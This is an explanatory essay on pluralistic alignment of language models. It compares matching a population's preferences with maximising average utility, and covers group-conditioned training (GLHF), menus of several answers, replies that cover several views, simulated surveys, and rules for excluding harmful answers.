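When groups don't overlap, a developer can train a separate policy for each. Real users belong to several groups at once, such as women, people over 45 and people who work from home. Ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, and most combinations would have too few users to learn from. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that avoids this, called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It keeps one policy and one weight for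 each group, and takes the training users one at a time:

1. It looks up the user's groups and averages those groups' policies according to their weights.
2. It shows the user two responses and records which one the user picks. In the more efficient version, it draws one of them from the averaged policy and the other at random from the rest.
3. In each of the user's groups, it shifts the policy towards the response the user picked and away from the other. It also raises the weight of a group whose policy already favoured that response more strongly than the average did.

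After training, a new user gets the average of all the policies that, during training, the algorithm would have given someone with the same memberships. Each training user supplies only one comparison, and the algorithm never receives utilities as input.

The guarantee extends the one for NLHF. With enough comparisons, no fixed policy beats GLHF's by more than a small margin within any of the listed groups. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed policy for that group, then approaches the bound that NLHF achieves for the whole population, which is 2.53 at β = 5. A group half the size needs twice as many training users overall, but adding groups requires few extra users because the error grows only logarithmically with their number.

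A worst-case factor of 2.53 is a weak guarantee, and Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger one for groups that nearly agree. Ignoring sampling error, at β = 5 a group loses at most 1.53 times the gap between giving each member their favourite and giving the group its best single policy. In a group where 95% want A and 5% want B, that gap is 0.05, so distortion is at most about 1.09. In a group split 70/30, the gap is 0.3 and the new bound is weaker than the old one. Groups therefore work best when their members want the same thing, which is also when matching preferences and maximising average utility stop conflicting.

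The list of groups should include one that contains everybody. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of user, who all want A. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second kind serves half of each group, for a distortion of 2, because those users belong to both groups. But it serves only a third of the population, for a distortion of 3.

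### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on human preferences from a public tasting, where people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1, and simulated one comparison per person by having the higher-rated coffee win. The analysis covered 3,369 people and six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, people with children, and people who work from home. They limited the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so no coffee could have a probability above about 73%.

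They also ran a synthetic version, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of person and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion of the group that did worst in each run, averaged over runs.

| Policy | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with group memberships | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without group memberships | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
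| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

NLHF gave the worst-off group about 78% of the utility it would have got from the best fixed policy for that group, and GLHF gave it about 93%. Serving coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than NLHF. When policies could move further from uniform, NLHF became better for the population as a whole but worse for older, female and less expert drinkers.

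Across all respondents, GLHF's distortion was 0.992 and NLHF's was 1.005. Distortion can fall below 1 because a group-conditioned policy can beat every fixed policy. Conditioning on these groups mostly helped people with unusual tastes and hardly changed the average.

The gain for the worst-off group is probably larger than a developer should expect from arbitrary groups. The researchers had already explored the data, and they picked three of the five subgroups partly because those groups' preferences ran against the population's. They didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group memberships. The coffee results also use perfectly consistent choices, for which the theoretical bound is infinite. With noisier choices (β = 4), the figures were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among all the replies a language model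 could write.

### When the model doesn't know who is asking

GLHF requires knowing each user's groups, both during and after training. A developer without that information could guess it from what the user writes, but acting on inaccurate guesses can lower average utility. Suppose the model guesses correctly with probability r for both kinds of user in the 70/30 example. Acting on the guess then gives an average utility of r, which is better than always giving A only if r exceeds 0.7. At 60% accuracy, acting on the guess lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.60, although it raises the minority's utility from 0 to 0.6.

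Even perfect knowledge of users' groups does not help if group membership carries no information about preferences, because averaging the group-conditioned policy over users gives a fixed policy with the same average utility. Brodkey and colleagues use this to show that no algorithm can improve on their worst-case factor when groups are uninformative. This case is realistic because people of similar demographic backgrounds often disagree.

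The alternative is to learn about the individual. PAL does this by placing a new user among shared prototypes. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, work from comparisons that don't record who made them. Their method finds the main directions in which the differences between preferred and rejected options vary, and uses a new user's answers to a few questions to weight each direction. They tested it on simulated control tasks such as driving and moving a robot arm, so how well it would work for text replies is an open question.

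Conditioning also reduces users' exposure to other answers, a loss that neither objective measures. When the model knows everyone's preferences, the overall frequencies of its answers match the population, but a user who wants A never sees B. Sorensen and colleagues give exposure to diverse ideas as one reason for wanting pluralistic models, and cite research suggesting that it improves deliberation.

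### Offering several answers

A model that doesn't know what a user wants can offer a choice. Suppose it draws k answers independently from one policy and the user takes the best of them. In the 70/30 example, a user who wants A is disappointed only if all k draws are B, and a user who wants B only if all k are A. With q as the probability of A in each draw, the share of users who find their favourite is

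1 − 0.7(1 − q)^k − 0.3q^k.

With one draw, the share of users who find their favourite is 0.3 + 0.4q, as before. With two draws, the slope of this share is 1.4(1 − q) − 0.6q, which is zero at q = 0.7. The matching policy is therefore best for two draws, and 79% of users find their favourite. The policy that always gives A offers the same answer twice, so it stays at 70%.

For larger k, the best policy gives A and B in the ratio (7/3)^(1/(k − 1)) to 1, which moves towards an even split.

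| Independent draws | Best probability of A | Best policy | Matching | Coin flip | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 58% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 55% | 97.2% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 70% |

These policies are the same as those that maximise the earlier inequality-averse welfare functions, with s = k − 1. A developer who shows two answers and cares only about average utility should therefore choose the same policy as one who shows a single answer and maximises Nash welfare. This is because a second A is worth nothing to a user who already has one, so adding probability to an answer helps more when that answer is more likely to be missing.

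With two possible answers, matching is the best policy for two independent draws, but with three it may not be. In the invented example of car-free streets, 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. The best policy for two draws gives these answers about 61%, 35% and 3% of the time, and on average 61.3% of residents find their favourite among the two draws, compared with 60% under matching.

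Filling a menu with independent draws wastes slots on repeated answers. Two draws from the 70/30 matching policy are identical 58% of the time. A planned menu that always contains A and B serves every user, and their choices split 70/30, which also matches the population. In the three-answer example, a planned menu of the two most popular answers serves 80% of users. The user's choice replaces conditioning, so the model doesn't have to know anything about the user.

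### What a menu can guarantee

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, compare a menu of k responses with a rival's single response when the distribution of preferences is unknown. The menu wins if a random user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's, or more. They prove that for every population there is a policy whose k independent draws win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival. This bound is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 90% for nine, and it approaches 100% as k grows.

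The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it, and a player wins if a random user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others. The game is symmetric, so it has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, and each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can gain by switching away from this policy, so no rival response can beat k draws from it more often than that. With k = 1, this is NLHF.

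No method can guarantee more, even with planned menus. If there are a very large number of responses and every possible ranking of them is equally common among users, a response outside the menu is as likely as each of the k responses in it to be a user's favourite among these k + 1. So 1/(k + 1) of users prefer it to everything on the menu.

Drawing more responses from an NLHF policy may add nothing. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, NLHF always gives that response, so a hundred draws are all the same. The menu's win rate against the response the other 49% favour stays at 51%. RLHF with a very small λ has the same problem. Cai and Zheng conclude that a method can be the best possible for producing one response and still be a poor way to produce several.

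But their guarantee protects only fairly large minorities. In the 70/30 example, always giving A beats B 70% of the time and never loses to A, so it meets the two-response guarantee of 67%. The guarantee is 75% for three responses and higher for more, so always giving A fails to meet it in those cases. In general, a policy can meet the guarantee for k responses without ever offering the favourite of a group that makes up less than 1/(k + 1) of the population.

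The equilibrium policy does better than the guarantee requires. For two draws it gives A about 60% of the time and B 40%, so it differs from the matching policy. Its menus contain a user's favourite 78% of the time, compared with 79% for matching. But they win 89% of the time against either answer, while menus from the matching policy win only 85% of the time against B. The game maximises the worst win rate, which here lowers average utility by about one percentage point.

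The developer also has to know how many answers users will see. Cai and Zheng show that a policy that meets the guarantee for k draws wins at least l/(k + 1) of the time when users see only l of them. A policy built for menus of four could therefore be guaranteed to win only 20% of the time when the interface shows one response, compared with 50% for NLHF. On the 70/30 question, one draw from the 60/40 policy has an average utility of 0.54, which is lower than the average utility from matching.

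Planned menus would avoid the repeated answers, but Cai and Zheng consider them impractical to train. With 20 possible responses there are 8,000 ordered menus of three, and the number grows exponentially with menu size. Drawing responses independently also lets a computer produce them in parallel. Planning a menu is easier when someone can list the main positions in advance, as with survey questions, because the developer can then ask for one answer per position.

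The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with language models. Its guarantees count wins without regard to how strongly users feel, so they don't translate directly into average utility. Its weakest assumption is that users pick the best response. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read a long list, and suggest that a second model could pick for them. That model would have to predict what the user wants, which is the problem the list was meant to avoid.

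### One reply that covers several views

A single reply can partly replace a menu of answers by setting out several positions, which is the aim of Overton pluralism. Models trained to be helpful in chat seem to shift towards such replies without being specifically trained to. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this shift explains much of the apparent loss of diversity after alignment.

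One study compared the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, mostly drawing five replies per question. The chat model's replies were more alike. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two replies to the same question was 0.36 for the chat model and 0.17 for the pretrained one. The chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long.

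To find out what had been lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how helpful each pretrained reply was and how much of it the chat model's reply covered. Pretrained replies with content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful, such as a block of computer code in response to an ordinary question. The researchers call the loss of such content quality control. They also found aggregation, meaning that one chat reply often combined points that the pretrained model had spread over several. When GPT-4 sorted the replies by stance, the pretrained model's replies were mostly either yes or no, while the chat model's replies mostly presented both sides and did so consistently.

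This is good evidence against treating every fall in variety as a loss to users, but it doesn't show that the chat model represents a population. It compares the chat model's answers with a pretrained model's, not with what people think or how many people hold each view. GPT-4 also rated helpfulness, so leaving out an unpopular opinion would have counted as acceptable if GPT-4 rated that opinion unhelpful. Aggregation can't explain the results on multiple-choice surveys, where a model has to choose one option and instruction-tuned models still match the public worse than pretrained ones do. The evidence also comes from Llama 2, which is an old, small model by now.

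Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* whether people find their own views in such replies. They asked 1,209 Americans to write their opinions on questions such as gun control, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well replies from eight models represented their own perspective. For each of 60 questions, the researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

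Each of the eight models covered only 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raised mean coverage from 39% to 48%, so the replies tended to miss the rarer views. Together, the eight replies covered 69% of viewpoints. Such a menu of eight answers represented far more people than any single reply did, but it still missed nearly a third of viewpoints.

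A cautious, balanced reply can avoid taking sides and still leave most readers feeling that it hasn't stated their position. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between scores on this benchmark and political neutrality.

### Length, false balance and single decisions

In the 70/30 example, a reply that covers both A and B is a compromise answer. If everybody values it at v, its average utility exceeds that of always giving A only if v is above 0.7. A planned menu is worth 1 minus the value lost to reading and choosing, so its value must also exceed 0.7. On a question where 95% of people agree, the threshold is 0.95, and a few extra paragraphs could easily reduce a reply's value by more than 5%. Covering several views therefore makes most sense on questions that divide people fairly evenly.

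A covering reply also scores badly on matching. If nobody ranks it first, its total variation distance from the first-choice shares is 1, the worst possible score, even if everyone is content with it. The reply could state the shares in words, for example that most residents favour expansion, but this would not change any of the distances used to measure matching.

False balance means presenting views as equals when the evidence or public support for them is very uneven. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring *validity* alongside coverage. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that appear in the reply, and validity is the share of the reply's viewpoints that people actually hold or regard as defensible. A reply about car-free streets that describes all three positions and invents a fourth has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.75. Adding views to a reply can raise coverage, but it lowers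 validity if nobody supports them.

Neither measure distinguishes a popular mistake from a correct answer. One such mistake, that the sky is blue because it reflects the oceans, was among the deliberately false answers in the study that used that question. Even Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer would include a misconception if enough people believed it. Lake and colleagues' controversial questions include one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A model that switches from answering "no" to presenting both sides becomes more pluralistic by their classification but less useful. For factual questions, a developer needs some standard of evidence as well as a count of how many people believe each answer.

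Finally, some tasks have room for only one answer. If an assistant books a restaurant for ten colleagues, seven of whom want Italian food and three of whom want Thai, it can't give each person a different answer because they will all eat in the same place. It can show them both options, but somebody still has to choose. The same is true when a model decides whether a forum post stays up, or which setting to use for a shared heating system. These cases involve the same trade-off as the 70/30 example. If the colleagues eat out every month, proportional draws would at least send them to the Thai restaurant about three times in ten.

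## Choosing an objective for a given use

A developer can choose different objectives for different uses of the same model, such as filling in a market researcher's questionnaire and advising someone about a divorce. Similarly, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that conduct appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant is not appropriate for a customer-service representative. In most cases, a developer can choose an objective by answering five questions. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

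1. Is the output a sample of opinion or advice to a person? If a researcher wants to know how a population would answer, the policy should match the population, mistakes included. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism crucial for this kind of use. Someone who asks for advice may act on the reply, so what matters is how good it is for that person, which favours average utility.

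2. Is there a correct answer? An adviser should give it every time, whatever share of people believe it. If nobody can check the answer yet, the majority view is often a better guess than a matched draw. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time (an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem), while a randomly chosen person is right 60% of the time. People often share the same misconception, though, which weakens this argument.

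3. Can the model find out what the user wants, or offer several answers? Either can shrink the conflict between the objectives, so a developer should try both before accepting a trade-off. Neither is enough when one decision binds everybody.

4. Will the same people face many draws? Suppose a group makes many shared decisions and splits 70/30 on each. If the same people are always in the minority, they never get their way under majority rule, but get it 30% of the time under proportional draws. If the minority is a new random 30% each time, everyone gets their way in 70% of decisions under majority rule and in only 58% under proportional draws. Repetition therefore favours matching only where there is a lasting minority. It counts against matching when one user repeats a question, because two draws from a 70/30 policy contradict each other 42% of the time.

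5. How bad is the worst answer that the population supports? This matters for an adviser under either objective. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that hard constraints such as safety, law and privacy should come before any optimisation.

### The argument for proportional chances

The best-developed defence of proportional chances comes from philosophers who write about lotteries. John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good can't be divided, a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims is a substitute, because it gives each person a chance instead of a share.

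Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, applies similar reasoning to votes. Under lottery voting, his name for random dictatorship, everybody votes and one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome. He imagines a society in which three quarters of people always want the cheaper option and one quarter would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. Over four decisions, majority rule gives the smaller group no wins. Coin tosses would give it two on average, which is more than its share of the population warrants. Lottery voting would give it one on average, although it would lose all four 32% of the time. Saunders accepts this risk because he thinks fairness lies in the procedure, not the results.

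He defends lottery voting only for disputes in which interests conflict, one group is persistently in the minority, no option is terrible, and the disagreement is not purely factual.

The argument transfers poorly to private advice. When a lottery decides a vote, the voters live with the result. When a chatbot draws an opinion to answer one user, the result affects that user and not the people whose opinions make up the target. The user could reasonably call the reply arbitrary, since nothing about their situation determined it. The lottery might still share out influence over public opinion, because a chatbot that gives millions of people the majority answer could make a minority view rarer. But a reply that covers several views also protects the minority's influence, without giving anyone advice at random.

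Broome's theory also gives less support to matching than it first appears to, because his weights are strengths of claims, not numbers of people. If the strength of a preference measured the strength of a claim, a fair policy for the earlier population, in which 70% care mildly and 30% care strongly, would give A 32% of the time, whereas a matching policy gives it 70% of the time. Fairness in his sense also does not ensure that anyone benefits. *Treating Broome Fairly* highlights his remark that fairness is perfectly achieved if all candidates get the same amount, even if that is nothing. Somebody who cares about benefit needs a separate reason to pursue it, as in the earlier example where everyone preferred a compromise to the matched draw.

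Matching reproduces prejudice too. If 30% of a population would refuse to let a flat to a foreigner, a matched adviser recommends refusing in 30% of its replies. Saunders would remove options that violate rights before holding the lottery, as courts strike down unjust laws. However, Amar (1984), who proposed electing representatives by lottery voting, thought part of its appeal was that judges would have less need to decide which minorities deserve special protection. A developer who removes prejudiced answers loses some of that advantage, because they have to make similar decisions.

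### The argument for average utility

The simplest argument for maximising average utility is that it produces the greatest total benefit for a given set of users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes, and then criticises, a more technical argument based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the preferences of every person and of the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that people have the same beliefs. If the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because an impartial decision-maker should choose as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected.

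The theorem does not show how to compare one person's utility with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy, since one person's severe illness plainly outweighs the inconvenience to another of wearing a mask. But they argue that every comparison needs a moral justification, which can't come from utility theory. In the 70/30 example, always giving A is best only if a unit of the minority's utility counts for less than 2.33 times a unit of the majority's. Matching avoids the comparison by giving each person's favourite equal weight regardless of what is at stake, which is also a moral judgement.

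A more practical worry is that the model may neglect minorities. Bao and colleagues point out that a model can have a high mean score while consistently failing one community. A developer can respond by reporting each group's utility or optimising one of the inequality-averse welfare functions described earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection to both objectives. Matching and average utility usually rely on what people say they prefer, which the researchers consider the wrong target. If users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, their answers are evidence about enjoyment, but not about whether the model ought to write the stories. Judgements of harm have a similar problem. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their labels will learn that the tropes are harmless, however many labels the developer collects.

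Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system should agree on standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. Preference data would then be evidence about what meets the standards. They suggest that if people fail to agree, developers can ask what people *would* agree to, and different people can use different systems when each system affects only its user. They also expect agreement on standards to be easier than agreement on a common scale for everyone's preferences. This is plausible, but they give arguments for it and no evidence. If people disagree about a standard, developers still need a rule for combining their views, so the proposal mainly changes what developers aggregate.

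### Simulating a survey

Suppose a charity wants to use a language model to estimate how the public would answer a new questionnaire before it pays for a real survey. The purpose of this simulation is to match the public's answers. Average utility has little meaning here because nobody is asking the model for help, and training it to please its readers could make the estimates worse.

In *silicon sampling*, a model answers a questionnaire many times, each time playing a person of a given age, sex, income and so on. Chat models do this badly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A all 200 times. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other families of instruction-tuned models similarly favoured particular numbers when asked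 for random ones.

Jang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from OpinionQA. When it played 100 different people, the total variation distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.46. When they asked it once per question to state the percentage of people giving each answer, the distance fell to 0.22. Asking for percentages is therefore a better way to estimate the public's answers, though it still assigns more than a fifth of them to the wrong options.

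Simulated people also agree with one another too much. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to 27 questions from the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less on every question and kept only about 24% of the human variance. An evaluator who checks only averages could miss this. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models against an unpublished 2010 experiment on how Korean consumers buy instant noodles. For the quantity bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that gave the pooled human distribution for every experimental condition. Even models that matched the human averages well could do worse than this baseline.

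For some uses, matching the distribution of answers to each question is still not enough. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A simulation that answers each question independently, with even odds of yes and no, matches the population's split on each question. But about half of its simulated respondents answer yes to one question and no to the other, which no one in the population does.

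Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They calculated the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for real respondents compared with each other. A score of 1 means that the simulation covers real people as well as another real sample would, and higher scores are worse.

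| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of shares and links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The language models did worse than a method that ignores all connections between a person's answers. With larger models, more reasoning or a full record of the respondent's earlier answers, some matched or slightly beat that method, but none beat the statistical model in the last row. The comparison favours the statistical methods, since Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to reproduce. It still shows that someone who already has the human answers should model them directly.

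A language model is more useful for questions that nobody has asked yet. Wang and colleagues weight simulated respondents to fit known survey results. They report a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out questions from 14 Pew surveys, at about 80 cents per survey. That accuracy may be good enough if the charity wants only the totals, but if it wants to know which people hold two views at once, it should also check the simulated respondents.

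### Advice on a contested question

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job abroad or stay near an ageing parent. In a survey, 70% of people say they would accept the job and 30% say they would stay. The model could reply in four ways.

If a model samples its advice to match the population's preferences, three users in ten get the advice to stay, whatever their circumstances. Two people in the same position can get opposite advice, and so can one person who asks twice. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that inconsistent advice from language models already affects users' judgements.

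The majority answer is at least consistent, and it has the higher average utility if users resemble the people surveyed and care equally strongly. But the survey asked people what they would do themselves, which is weak evidence about what would be good for a particular user. With the majority answer, someone who is very close to their parent gets the same advice as someone who hasn't spoken to theirs in years.

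A compromise would be to accept the job for one year, which could suit almost everybody or nobody. Saunders gives the example of a project that people would rather fund fully or not at all, because a small budget wouldn't be enough to complete it. Similarly, a year abroad may be too short to help a career but long enough to miss a parent's last good year. A developer should ask people to rate compromises before training a model to prefer them.

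The last option, and the best default here, is to set out both views with the reasons for each and ask the user what matters most to them. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect of a good assistant, which helps the person make an informed decision when a choice is hard and does not pretend to know the better option. Sorensen and colleagues also recommend covering several views when giving advice, and they suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has to limit false balance. The reply can then state the share of the population that holds each view, but those shares no longer determine which advice the user gets.

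If the user answers the question, the model can give a specific recommendation. If the user insists on a one-word reply from the start, the majority answer is more defensible than one drawn at random.

Current models may not do this reliably. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between people or missing information. Only 13.7% of the replies recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably. The researchers wrote the prompts to expose such failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

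### Excluding a harmful answer

Suppose 2% of people, when asked how to stop a neighbour's dog barking, favour poisoning it. A model that matches the population's preferences will suggest poisoning in about 20 of every 1,000 replies. A tester who samples 50 replies has a 36% chance of never seeing that suggestion.

Maximising average utility avoids the suggestion to poison the dog only because few people like it. If most users favoured poison, the same objective could select it every time, because the average measures users' satisfaction and leaves out the dog and its owner. A developer therefore needs a rule about harm under either objective.

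The simplest rule for excluding answers is a minimum share. Countries with proportional representation often require a party to win 5% to 10% of the vote before it gets any seats, and Saunders considers a similar threshold for lottery voting. A 10% threshold would remove the suggestion to poison the dog, but it would also remove a harmless suggestion that 3% of people make, such as walking the dog for the neighbour, and keep a prejudice that 30% share. Saunders gives a better reason for exclusion when he discusses racist groups. He says their policies are unacceptable because they are unjust, and would still be unacceptable if the groups won a majority. By this standard, the developer should exclude the poisoning suggestion because it would harm the dog and its owner.

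It is harder to say who may decide. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't specify in advance how a model should behave in every situation, so a range of stakeholders should take part in alignment. Bao and colleagues count people as legitimate stakeholders if a decision materially affects their welfare, rights or responsibilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, who also tend to know more about it. Leibo and colleagues worry that pursuing alignment may involve one group imposing its values on others.

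These concerns suggest that a developer should decide some exclusions alone and consult on others. It can reasonably exclude illegal acts and serious harm to others on its own authority, since waiting for a public process would leave people unprotected. It has much less right to exclude a lawful opinion because its staff find it offensive. In those cases it should consult the people affected on both sides, publish the rule and let outsiders challenge it.

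The developer can exclude the answer by removing it from the target and dividing the remaining shares by 0.98, so an answer with 70% support rises to 71.4%. The new target's total variation distance from the original is only 0.02, but a model that matches the new target has a proportionality level of 0 against the original, so readers need both figures. For a survey simulation, the developer should leave the answer in, because a researcher who studies attitudes to cruelty needs to know that 2% of people support it.

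### What to report

A developer who has chosen one objective should still report results on both, so that others can see what the choice cost.

- *Use and population.* State what the model is for, whose preferences count, how the groups are weighted and when the data were collected. Say whether the target consists of survey answers, first choices or pairwise rates.
- *Distance from the target.* Give at least two measures, and list any answers that the model never gives. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) reports simulated surveys that looked close to the human results by Jensen-Shannon divergence but far from them by a chi-square score.
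- *Baselines.* Compare the model with simple alternatives, such as giving every answer equally often, and with the distance between two random halves of the human data.
- *Average utility.* Explain who rated the replies, on what scale and whether they were the people the model will serve. A win rate can accompany this figure but can't replace it.
- *Group utilities.* Give the average for each group along with its size, and say how much more the worst-off group's utility would have to count before a different policy became best.
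- *The cost of the choice.* For a matching policy, give its average utility beside the highest that any policy could achieve. For a maximising policy, give its distance from the target.
- *Exclusions.* List the kinds of answer removed, the share of people who favoured them, the ground for removing them and who decided. Give the distance from the target before and after.
- *Whole respondents.* For a simulated survey, report whether the combinations of answers resemble those of real people, as well as the shares for each question.
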